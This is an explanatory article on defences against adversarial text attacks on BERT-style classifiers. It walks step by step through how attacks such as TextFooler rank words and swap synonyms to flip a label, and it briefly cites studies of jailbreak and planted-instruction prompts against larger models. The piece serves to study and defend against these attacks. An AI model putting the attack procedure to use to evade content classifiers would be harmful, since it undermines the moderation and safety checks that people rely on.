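# Denoising defences against adversarial text and the risk of semantic drift

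## How does an adversarial text fool a classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. It can flag abusive comments, separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, or sort news stories by topic. An adversarial text is a slightly altered sentence that should keep its meaning for a human reader but makes the classifier choose the wrong category. A denoising defence tries to undo the alteration. It takes the altered text, or the numbers a neural network has computed from it, and estimates the clean text (the sentence before it was altered) or the numbers the network would have computed from that.

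Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Attacks on text swap or misspell whole words, so the changes are visible, but they can still fool a classifier. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) fooled Amazon's commercial sentiment service on every film review they attacked. Changing a single word can be enough, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) showed in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. A small network had classified a news item headed "seoul allies calm on nuclear shock" as science and technology with 74% confidence. After they changed "nuclear" to "atomic", the network classified it as world news with 87% confidence.

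### From words to a label

Most experiments on denoising defences use BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, or a close relative. BERT is a masked language model, which means Google trained it to predict words hidden from sentences. To turn it into a classifier, an engineer adds a small output component, the classifier head, to the rest of the network, the encoder, and trains both on labelled examples. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked the standard small version, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

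Suppose a news site uses a classifier to sort headlines into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and one headline is "Striker apologises to United fans after angry outburst". The classifier first splits the headline into tokens (whole words for common words, fragments for rare ones) and puts a special marker in front. Its encoder looks up a starting vector of 768 numbers for each token. Each layer then recomputes every vector using the others, so the vector for "United" comes to depend on "striker" and "fans" and ends up closer to football than to airlines. The last layer's output vectors are called the hidden state, or hidden representation, of the text.

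The classifier head usually takes the vector at the opening marker and turns it into one raw score, a logit, for each topic. Say the logits are 3.2 for Sports, 0.2 for World, −0.5 for Business and −0.6 for Sci/Tech. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum:

p(Sports) = e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^0.2 + e^−0.5 + e^−0.6) ≈ 24.5 / 26.9 ≈ 0.91

World gets about 0.05 and the other two about 0.02 each, so the label is Sports.

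Swapping a word changes one of the classifier's input vectors, and each layer spreads that change to the other tokens, so the hidden state changes too. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) describe the failure geometrically, with the clean text on the correct side of the boundary between two labels and a close neighbour on the wrong side. This description does little to explain why the neighbour is misclassified. Part of the reason may be that classifiers depend on very few words. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, or about nine words in an average-length review. They suspected that the model's label for a long text depends on a handful of keywords.

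### Ranking the words, then replacing them

The attacker starts from a text x with correct label y and looks for a text x′ that the classifier labels differently but whose similarity to x stays above some minimum. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, normally the label and its confidence score. In a white-box attack, the attacker also sees the parameters and gradients, and can use them to calculate which words influence the label. The usual black-box attack identifies these words by trial and has two stages.

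The first stage gives every word w an importance score, which Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, write as

I(w) = f_y(x) − f_y(x without w)

where f_y is the model's score for the correct label. Some attacks use the probability and some the logit. With invented probabilities, the headline about the striker gives the following, starting from a confidence of 0.91 in Sports:

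| Word removed | Confidence in Sports without it | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| striker | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| fans | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| United | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| outburst | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| to, after | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| angry | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| apologises | 0.93 | −0.02 |

A negative score means that the headline looks more like sport once the word has gone.

In the second stage the attacker goes down the list and tries substitutes. For "striker" the candidates might be "forward", which leaves Sports at 0.80, and "attacker", which lowers it to 0.56. Neither changes the label, so the attacker keeps the more damaging one and moves on to "fans". "Admirers" lowers Sports to 0.50, while "supporters" lowers it to 0.41 and raises World to 0.52, which flips the label. The adversarial text reads "Attacker apologises to United supporters after angry outburst". The attack changed two words out of eight and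 called the model 13 times: once for the intact headline, eight times for the deletions and four times for the candidates. The search is greedy, meaning that it never revisits an earlier choice.

The attack's success depends mostly on ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues let their attack pick words at random instead, changing the same share of words in the same way, BERT still classified 80.8% of news items correctly, compared with 12.5% when the attack used the ranking. A defence that disrupts the importance scores therefore has a good chance of making the attack fail, and denoising disrupts them to some extent.

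Four attacks recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they rank words and where they get substitutes:

- TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, scores a word by deleting it, takes up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors, and discards those with the wrong part of speech or too great an effect on the sentence's overall similarity.
- BERT-Attack scores a word by masking it and asks a second BERT for substitutes that fit the context, which on news items took 213 queries on average against TextFooler's 357.
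- TextBugger ranks whole sentences before it ranks the words inside them, and mixes synonym swaps with small misspellings such as "fo0lish" for "foolish".
- PWWS, from Ren and colleagues, draws on the WordNet dictionary and on lists of names, finds the best substitute for every word first, and then orders the replacements by combining the word's importance with the damage its substitute does.

All four date from 2018 to 2020, and they are still the reference points. One reason is that TextAttack, the software library most researchers use to run attacks, contained only methods from before 2021, as Wang and Lin (2025) note in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. Newer work also builds on the same ideas. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again concerns word-level attacks, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text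 Scoring Models* (2026) describes how synonym substitution has spread from classifiers to the models that rank search results.

### The usual test

Four datasets supply most of the numbers:

- AG News holds short news items, about 43 words each, in the four topics of the example above, with 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing.
- IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews, favourable or unfavourable, with an average length of over 200 words.
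- SST-2 poses the same favourable-or-unfavourable question about single sentences from film reviews.
- QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the model must decide whether the sentence contains the answer.

An attacker with no restrictions can rewrite a text until it means something else, and some early attacks sometimes replaced every word. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed limits that most later papers on defences say they follow. The adversarial text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the clean text, measured as the cosine of the angle between the vectors that the Universal Sentence Encoder produces for the two texts. The attacker may try at most 50 candidates per word. In the paper's trials on AG News, a longer list hardly helped the attacker, and long lists tend to include many words that are not synonyms. The attacker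 may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, whose texts are much longer, which comes to about 13 and 20 words respectively for texts of average length. The attacker may also call the model at most 50 times per word of text, or 2,200 times for a news item of 44 words.

The similarity threshold is the weakest of these limits, because a high score does not prove that the meaning has survived. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the attack changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations" in a news item, an error any football supporter would notice, and the classifier moved the story from Sports to World. *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, reports similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 for BERT-Attack but warns that such figures do not guarantee that an altered request still works as an attack, or is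 even valid web traffic. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) likewise holds that a robustness test must check meaning and fluency as well as changed labels. The TextFooler study offers some reassurance, since human judges gave the original and altered versions of a film-review sentence the same label 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, the classifier's "wrong" answer may have been defensible.

Researchers report three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. Query count is the average number of times the attacker calls the model per attack, and a higher count means the attack takes more work. Because attacks are slow, most papers run them on a random sample of 1,000 texts. Wang and Lin criticise this practice and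 used entire test sets instead. On SST-2, they found that undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.6% under TextFooler and to 28.1% under TextBugger.

### Why figures from different papers do not line up

Accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's limits as much as on the model. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, the same BERT model's accuracy under attack on the same short film-review sentences fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Even with the check on, their original attack on AG News produced texts whose average similarity to the originals was only 0.57, far below the 0.84 that the 2021 benchmark requires. A defence that works against an attacker under the stricter rule may well fail under the looser one.

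Agreeing on the limits has not solved the problem either. The table gives results for TextFooler on AG News, and its last three rows come from papers that share, at least nominally, the 2021 limits. InfoBERT is a defence that adds terms to the training objective to filter out noisy information.

| Experiment | BERT, clean accuracy | BERT under attack | BERT with InfoBERT under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
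| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | 94.2% | 12.5% | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 benchmark | 94.5% | 19.1% | 31.8% |
| Hoang and colleagues, 2023 | 94.2% | 36.8% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, DiffuseDef, 2024 | 94.4% | 10.2% | 35.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly differs between the three papers with common limits, but the accuracy of the same undefended model under the same named attack ranges from 10.2% to 36.8%. Comparing the undefended figure from the 2023 paper with the InfoBERT figure from the 2024 paper would therefore wrongly suggest that InfoBERT lowers accuracy under attack. Subtracting each paper's own baseline does not make the results comparable, because InfoBERT then adds 12.7, 10.7 or 25.3 percentage points depending on the paper. The cause is unclear. Hoang and colleagues' list of settings gives the limit on changed words twice and omits the similarity threshold, so a stricter threshold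 might explain their high figures, but so could differences in training or software. It is safe to compare two defences only when they appear in the same table of the same paper.

The size of the models also limits what we can conclude from the numbers. Wang and Lin left generative models out of their benchmark because, in preliminary tests, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion) classified clean texts less accurately than BERT and its relatives. That was in January 2025, and both models are small by current standards. The result justifies using BERT-sized encoders as a test bed for classification, but it doesn't show how the largest models of late 2026 would perform.

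### Three families of defence

Li and colleagues, in the DiffuseDef paper, sort the defences into training-based, ensembling-based and denoising-based methods.

Training-based methods change the model before anyone attacks it. The main one is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them. FreeLB++, the best performer in the 2021 benchmark, perturbs the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the model's loss. It raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack on AG News from 19.1% to 51.5% without reducing accuracy on clean text. However, a model trained with these methods may learn to resist little beyond the kind of perturbation it saw in training.

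Ensembling-based methods work at inference time. They make several randomised copies of the input text, for instance by masking random words or swapping in random synonyms, and average the model's outputs over the copies. This takes more computation, since each copy needs a full pass through the network. Ten copies take about 459 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 46 billion for plain BERT.

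Denoising-based methods map the representation of an attacked text to a point near that of the clean text. Some pass the hidden state through a denoiser, a component trained to estimate the clean hidden state. Others repair the words, and the encoder then computes a new hidden state from the repaired sentence. In both cases the denoiser does not have access to the clean text, and it must process every input, most of which have not been attacked. It can therefore also introduce semantic drift, a change of meaning caused by the correction itself.

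## Can an attacked sentence's representation be projected back among clean ones?

A denoiser that corrects hidden states needs some description of where the hidden states of clean texts lie. The sentence embedding, which is the vector that BERT's classifier head reads, has 768 dimensions, but clean texts probably occupy only a small part of that space. News stories differ in a limited number of ways, such as topic, tone and the people involved, so their embeddings should gather near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold. It curves through three-dimensional space, but a traveller on it can move in only two independent directions. The off-manifold conjecture holds that clean data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold and that adversarial examples lie off it.

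If the conjecture is right, it helps explain why small changes fool a classifier. Training constrains the classifier's outputs near the manifold, where the training texts lie, but leaves them more or less arbitrary elsewhere. The boundary between two labels can then pass very close to clean texts without misclassifying any of them, and an attacker who moves a text off the manifold may cross the boundary with only a small change.

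The idea comes from research on images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier versions, starting with a mathematical analysis by Tanay and Griffin in 2016. The most encouraging result for a defender comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). In its experiments on images of letters and digits, projecting an adversarial image onto the manifold almost always recovered the original, because the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. The paper also considered adversarial images that stay on the manifold, which it treated as ordinary generalisation errors. Projection cannot correct these because they are already on the manifold.

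### Learning the surface from clean texts

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) applied the idea to text. The manifold of news stories has no known formula, so the paper's method, TMD, trains a neural network to produce points on it.

They start by fine-tuning BERT on the classification task and computing the embedding t of every training text. They then train two networks against each other. A generator G turns random numbers into an artificial embedding, and a discriminator D estimates whether a given embedding is real or artificial. D improves at telling them apart and G improves at making D fail, until the artificial embeddings resemble real ones. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. (The word "adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks and has nothing to do with attacks on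 classifiers.)

An ordinary GAN has an important weakness for this purpose, because its outputs form one connected piece while embeddings of real texts seem to fall into separate clusters. The outputs are connected because the random input z comes from a normal distribution, which covers one connected space, and the generator is continuous. A generator that covers two clusters must therefore also produce points in the gap between them, where no clean text lies.

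Nguyen and Luu therefore use a variant, InfoGAN, whose generator takes a second input: a discrete code c with K possible values. Each value can select a different cluster. A third network, Q, looks at an embedding and estimates which code it belongs to, and training rewards the generator for embeddings from which Q can recover the code. The full objective is

min over G, Q, r and max over D of: V(D, G) − λ·L_I(G, Q) + L_P(r)

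V measures how well the discriminator separates real from artificial embeddings. L_I is the average of log Q(c | G(z, c)), which is high when Q recovers the codes, and λ sets its weight. L_P adjusts r, the frequency of each code, to match the share of real texts that Q assigns to that code. L_P seems dispensable, because in all three BERT experiments the best settings found included a learning rate of zero for r, so the frequencies never changed.

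The trained generator for BERT on IMDB turns 90 input numbers, including the code, into an embedding of 768. When a new text arrives, TMD computes its embedding t and replaces it in three steps:

c_t = Q(c | t)

z* = the z_i among k random draws z_1, …, z_k that minimises ‖G(z_i, c_t) − t‖

t̂ = G(z*, c_t)

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. TMD picks the cluster, generates k clean-looking embeddings from it, and keeps the one nearest to t. The classifier head then labels t̂ instead of t. TMD does this to every input, attacked or not.

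An invented example with two numbers per embedding shows the steps. Suppose that code 1 generates points (2, z), which are sports stories, and code 2 generates points (−2, z), which are world news, with z drawn from a standard bell curve. The classifier answers Sports whenever the first number is larger than the second. That rule is right for about 98% of clean texts, but its boundary runs diagonally between the clusters and cuts through the thin upper end of the sports cluster. A clean sports story sits at (2, 0.8). An attacker swaps some words and moves it to (1.4, 2.1), which the classifier labels World. Q assigns this point to code 1, whose line is much closer, and TMD draws four values of z:

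| z | Generated embedding | Distance from (1.4, 2.1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | (2, −0.7) | 2.86 | Sports |
| 0.3 | (2, 0.3) | 1.90 | Sports |
| 0.9 | (2, 0.9) | 1.34 | Sports |
| 1.5 | (2, 1.5) | 0.85 | Sports |

TMD keeps (2, 1.5), and the label returns to Sports. The embedding is still some way from the clean one at (2, 0.8) because the attack moved the story 0.6 off the line and 1.3 along it, and projection can only undo the movement off the line.

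### Do adversarial texts leave the surface?

Nguyen and Luu also used the generator to test the conjecture. They defined a text's distance from the manifold as ‖t − t̂‖ and measured it for three versions of film reviews from the IMDB test set: the clean review, an adversarial version made with BERT-Attack, and a version in which they replaced the same proportion of words with random synonyms. The third version is an important control because, without it, a large distance might only mean that swapping words makes a text odd.

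The randomly altered reviews lay almost exactly as far from the manifold as the clean ones, while the adversarial reviews lay clearly further away. This held for BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet. All the clean reviews came from the test set, so their short distances can't be due to the generator memorising them.

This is decent evidence that adversarial embeddings are unusual, but it does not show in what way. An attack normally stops as soon as the label flips, so the attacked text tends to lie just past the decision boundary, in the sparse region between clusters. Random synonyms seldom move a text there. The extra distance could therefore come from being near the boundary, in which case a clean but ambiguous review might show it too. Comparing adversarial texts with clean texts that the classifier classifies with low confidence would help to show whether proximity to the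 boundary explains the distance, but Nguyen and Luu's control does not provide that comparison. The test also covers only one dataset and one attack, and it measures distance from whatever surface the generator learned.

### What projection does for accuracy

Nguyen and Luu attacked 1,000 texts per dataset under the 2021 benchmark's limits. The third dataset, Yelp, consists of customer reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. The figures are for the standard small BERT, first undefended and then with TMD:

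| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4% → 94.3% | 39.2% → 70.0% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| IMDB | 92.2% → 92.2% | 6.5% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
| Yelp | 95.3% → 95.2% | 13.7% → 36.8% | 10.5% → 40.9% | 2.8% → 28.6% |

These gains are large, and clean accuracy barely fell. RoBERTa gained even more on IMDB, going from 1.0% to 66.8% under TextFooler. TMD beat the other defences the paper tested in most comparisons, but an ensembling method that substitutes random synonyms did better on IMDB under PWWS (41.4%), and an adversarial training method did much better on Yelp under BERT-Attack (43.8%). TMD also increased the time BERT needed to classify 1,000 reviews from 27 to 56 seconds.

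TMD helped the larger version of BERT more on IMDB than on AG News. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.1% to 58.2%. On AG News, accuracy rose only from 20.8% to 30.5% under TextFooler and from 26.2% to 30.0% under BERT-Attack, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. The larger model has longer embeddings and needed a larger generator, which perhaps learned a poorer surface.

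The defence depends heavily on how well the generator leaves the gaps between clusters empty. Nguyen and Luu replaced InfoGAN with DCGAN, which has the same backbone but no discrete code, so its outputs form one connected piece. On IMDB under BERT-Attack, accuracy dropped from 33.7% to 4.3% with BERT and from 51.6% to 2.9% with RoBERTa. The usual quality measures gave little indication of this, since clean accuracy with BERT fell only from 92.2% to 92.0% and reconstruction error rose by about a fifth. Accuracy under attack probably dropped because the connected generator can produce points in the gaps, so it reproduces an adversarial embedding there instead of moving it into a cluster.

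Randomness may contribute to TMD's results, but it can't account for most of them. TMD draws new random numbers for each input, so its confidence scores fluctuate, which might confuse an attacker even if the projection is poor. But the DCGAN version also draws random numbers, and it barely improved on the undefended model's 1.0%.

### The nearest clean-looking point may carry the wrong label

Nguyen and Luu found that searching more thoroughly for the nearest point did not reliably improve protection. As the number of draws k grew, robustness peaked and then declined slightly. Refining each draw with ten steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts z to shrink the distance, did not help at any step size they tried. Accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to between 26.5% and 33.1%, depending on the step size. With 1,000 texts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5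 percentage points, so only the lowest is clearly worse.

They attribute this to a thorough search reaching values of z that the bell curve rarely produces. The generator was trained on few such values, so its outputs there may not resemble any clean text. The same happens in the two-number example. With thousands of draws instead of four, one would land near z = 2.1 and generate (2, 2.1). That point is closer to the attacked embedding, at a distance of 0.6, but the classifier labels it World. The coarse search, with four draws, worked because it returned a more typical sports story.

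A closer match to the attacked embedding preserves more of what was particular to the text, but also more of what the attacker did, including the part that changed the label. The distance in the formula doesn't show how close the match should be, because it measures closeness to the attacked text rather than the clean one.

*CASN* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a method built for detection, shows the same problem. It trains a network to move hidden states step by step towards regions where clean ones are common, a technique related to diffusion denoising. With 90 steps on SST-2, the hidden states of adversarial texts moved so much further than those of clean texts that a detector based on this distance would rank a random adversarial text above a random clean one 99.8% of the time. But when Bao and colleagues gave the denoised hidden states back to the classifier, its accuracy on the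 adversarial texts rose only from 4.8% to 8.0%. On AG News it rose from 12.8% to 24.5%, and on IMDB from 20.8% to 39.3%. Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed.

On SST-2, the denoiser flagged nearly every attacked text as out of place, but then projected nearly all of them among clean texts with the wrong label. In the image experiments, by contrast, projection recovered the original almost every time. Part of the difference may be that a changed pixel pattern looks like noise, whereas a sentence with a substituted word is usually still a sentence, and its embedding can legitimately lie near clean texts with another label.

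The 8.0% and TMD's much higher figures are not directly comparable. Bao and colleagues measured whether denoising repairs adversarial texts that already exist. In Nguyen and Luu's test, the attacker had to find a text that fools the defended model, so a failed search counts as a success for the defence even if projection would have repaired few existing adversarial texts. Accuracy under attack is therefore weaker evidence that projection recovers the clean representation than it first appears.

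Adversarial texts can be harder to tell from clean ones when the attack preserves meaning better. Bao and colleagues also tested older detectors that estimate how densely clean embeddings surround a text. On AG News, the best of these ranked TextFooler's texts correctly against clean ones 92.3% of the time, but only 67.0% when a variant of TextFooler had to keep closer to the original meaning. On IMDB the same change made little difference (90.1% and 88.3%). At least on some datasets, then, part of the distance between adversarial and clean texts comes from clumsy substitutions, and a more careful attacker leaves less of that distance for a denoiser to use.

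### Removing the dominant direction

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PURE, which takes the vectors that BERT's last layer computes for all the tokens in a sentence, finds their dominant direction, and removes it. PURE has no generator and learns no model of clean texts.

For a sentence of n tokens, the vectors form a matrix X with n rows and d columns (768 for the small BERT). Singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any such matrix as a sum of simple layers:

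X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each v is a direction in the embedding space, each u gives the tokens' relative positions along that direction, and each σ gives the direction's overall strength. PURE subtracts the strongest layer:

X′ = X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ = X − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The product Xv₁ gives how far each token extends along v₁, and subtracting that component leaves every token at zero in that direction. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (4, 1), (4, 2) and (6, −2). Their dominant direction is the first axis, so PURE turns them into (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −2). This removes the large component they shared and keeps their differences along the second axis. PURE's operation is also a projection, but onto the space at right angles to v₁, and v₁ is different for every sentence.

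After the subtraction, PURE mixes the token vectors using attention that has no trainable parameters, then averages them into one sentence vector. The engineer fine-tunes the whole model as usual with these operations in place, so the classifier learns to classify without the dominant direction. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that common words such as "the" tend to line up with that direction, which gives attackers a predictable way to move a text's vector. They also expect that spreading the vectors more evenly over all directions should leave fewer weak spots near the decision boundary.

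On SST-2, PURE raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Adversarial training methods in the same comparison reached at most 12.6% under TextFooler. PURE also raised accuracy under attack from 25.3% to 67.9% on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, and from 4.0% to 37.2% on customer reviews, where clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points. It adds about a tenth to the time needed to classify a text. Wang and colleagues used entire test sets and the default settings of the TextAttack library, so their figures aren't comparable with those for TMD.

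Their experiments with parts of the method weaken the case that the dominant direction is where the attack sits. These are accuracies under attack on SST-2:

| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| Direction removed, plain averaging | 10.3% | 35.2% | 16.8% |
| Attention without removal | 16.1% | 40.2% | 21.8% |
| Both, exact SVD | 24.5% | 44.6% | 30.2% |
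| Both, randomised SVD | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |

Removal alone adds four percentage points to accuracy under TextFooler, less than the attention step adds by itself. The two work much better together. The last row uses a faster, approximate SVD that starts from random numbers, and this randomness raises accuracy further. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, nearly all the gain comes from the randomness. Accuracy under TextFooler was 2.3% without a defence, 3.9% with the exact SVD and 17.2% with the randomised one. Wang and colleagues suspect that unpredictable results make the attacker's search harder. If so, the randomness does hinder attacks, but not by removing adversarial information.

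*Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) ranked directions by how much sentence embeddings vary along them across a dataset. It found that attacks leave a residue in the middle of the ranking, beyond the leading directions that the classifier mainly uses. PURE instead ranks directions across the tokens of one sentence, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but this finding makes it less plausible that deleting one leading direction works by deleting the attack. It seems more likely that PURE changes what the classifier relies on, so that the same swapped word changes its answer less.

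The dominant direction also matters less in newer kinds of model. Wang and colleagues tested a generative language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with under a billion parameters. Removing one direction raised SST-2 accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but made no difference under PWWS. Removing three gave 13.2% under TextFooler, and removing five gave 13.7% but cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. They attribute this to generative models spreading information, and any attack on it, over several directions.

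### Newer tests of the conjecture

The closest recent counterpart to Nguyen and Luu's test uses a masked language model instead of a generator. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid each word of a text in turn, filled the gap with three words predicted by RoBERTa, and counted how often the new versions changed the classifier's label. If these replacements pull a text towards the manifold, a clean text should stay put and keep its label, while an adversarial one should move. As expected, the share of changed labels clustered around zero for clean news items and was usually higher for adversarial ones. A detector using this share alone achieved an F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.985 out of 1 on TextFooler's attacks on BERT.

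The result fits the conjecture, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the distance test. Almost any edit will change the label of a text just past the decision boundary, whether or not the text has left a manifold. Zhang and colleagues say TextFooler is easy to detect partly because its texts stay close to the boundary.

Language models' representations may not form a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the tables of starting vectors in four language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On a smooth surface, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point should grow as a fixed power of r, and that power is the surface's dimension. Around many tokens the power changed abruptly, and they rejected the hypothesis for all four models. They studied the vectors of single tokens before any layer had processed them,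 so the result does not directly refute TMD's assumption about sentence embeddings. TMD needs clean embeddings to be confined to thin regions that a generator can imitate. Those regions don't have to be perfectly smooth, but many irregular points would make them harder to imitate.

Work on larger models has mostly studied attacks that insert or disguise instructions, which alter a text far more than swapping a few synonyms does. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, with and without instructions planted in a retrieved document. It treated each hidden state as a point, linked points closer together than a threshold, and recorded when groups merged and loops appeared as the threshold grew. In every model, the hidden states of attacked inputs were more spread out and formed fewer,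 larger structures. This supports the idea that attacks change the geometry of hidden states, but the analysis describes thousands of inputs together, and a denoiser has to correct one input at a time.

*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that the distances from tokens to their nearest neighbours were much the same in harmless and adversarial prompts, as was the number of independent directions in which those neighbours spread out. The choice of layer also matters. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the representations of prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training start out near those of openly malicious prompts and move in among those of harmless prompts in later layers. If word substitutions behave similarly,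 a defence that examines only the last layer may be looking where an attack is hardest to detect. Nguyen and Luu projected only the final embedding and left open whether correcting an intermediate layer would work better.

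## How does a diffusion layer remove noise from a hidden state?

DiffuseDef, which Li and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025, uses a diffusion model to adjust the hidden state of an incoming text, whereas TMD replaces the text's embedding with a generated one. Diffusion models, the technology behind most picture generators, are neural networks that learn to estimate the random noise in an input. They turn pure noise into a picture by subtracting a little of the estimated noise many times. DiffuseDef starts from the hidden state of a real text, so it needs only a few subtractions. Like TMD, it works on the output of the encoder's last layer, just before the classifier head.

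### Training on artificial noise

Li and colleagues first train the encoder and the classifier head for ten passes through the training texts, normally with an adversarial training method such as FreeLB++. They then freeze both parts and train a small network inserted between them, the diffusion layer. It consists of one transformer layer, much like each of BERT's twelve, and a component that supplies the number of the current noise step. It adds about 10 million parameters to BERT's 110 million.

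Only the diffusion layer learns in the second stage. Its training examples are hidden states of clean texts to which the training program has added noise in up to 30 steps (10 for IMDB). Each step shrinks the state slightly and adds Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve:

h_t = √(1 − β_t)·h_{t−1} + √β_t·ε

Here h_t is the hidden state after t steps, ε is a fresh vector of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and β_t sets how much noise step t adds. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so a single formula leads straight from the clean state h to any step:

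h_t = √ᾱ_t·h + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε, where ᾱ_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t)

The factor √ᾱ_t is the share of the clean state that remains, and √(1 − ᾱ_t) is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension.

For every training example, the program picks a random step t and a random ε, computes h_t, and feeds h_t and t to the layer. The layer outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(h_t, t), and training minimises the squared error:

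L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(h_t, t)‖²

Suppose one number in the clean state is 0.80 and the noise drawn for it is 1.2. At step 5 the layer receives 0.996 × 0.80 + 0.086 × 1.2 ≈ 0.90 and should output the noise, 1.2. Since 0.90 alone doesn't determine the noise, the layer has to use the other 767 numbers in the vector and the vectors of the other tokens. This works only to the extent that clean states follow regular patterns.

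The diffusion layer trains only on clean hidden states and Gaussian noise, never on adversarial texts, although FreeLB++ does expose the encoder to perturbed word vectors.

Li and colleagues raise β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The paper does not list the values in between, so the amounts of noise below are calculated from the two endpoints, assuming the rise takes all 30 steps, as their settings suggest.

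| Step t | β_t | Share of clean state left | Noise per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.999 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.0022 | 0.998 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.0028 | 0.996 | 0.086 |
| 30 | 0.0200 | 0.859 | 0.512 |

### One step of noise, five steps of denoising

When a text arrives for classification, the encoder computes its hidden state h once. DiffuseDef makes ten copies and adds different random noise to each, in the amount that belongs to step 1. It then passes every copy through the diffusion layer five times, labelling the passes as steps 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. After each pass it updates the copy:

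h_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(h_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(h_t, t)) + √β_t·z

where α_t = 1 − β_t and z is another vector of random numbers. The formula subtracts only a fraction of the estimated noise (about 3% of it at step 5) because a single estimate is rough, and the next pass can then make a better one. Finally, DiffuseDef averages the ten denoised copies and gives the average to the classifier head.

DiffuseDef adds less noise than its diffusion layer was trained on at the step where denoising starts. On the schedule above, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per dimension, whereas in training the noise at step 5 was about 0.086. If the layer's estimates are as large as they were in training, about 1 per dimension, the first pass subtracts roughly 0.033 from each number. This is more than three times the added noise, so the excess has to come out of the hidden state itself.

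Li and colleagues seem to leave out the noise deliberately. They treat the incoming hidden state h as if it were already partway through denoising, and they use only a few passes so that the result stays close to h. In effect, the attacker's distortion takes the place of the missing noise. A clean text has no such distortion, but the layer still subtracts something from its hidden state, which can cause semantic drift.

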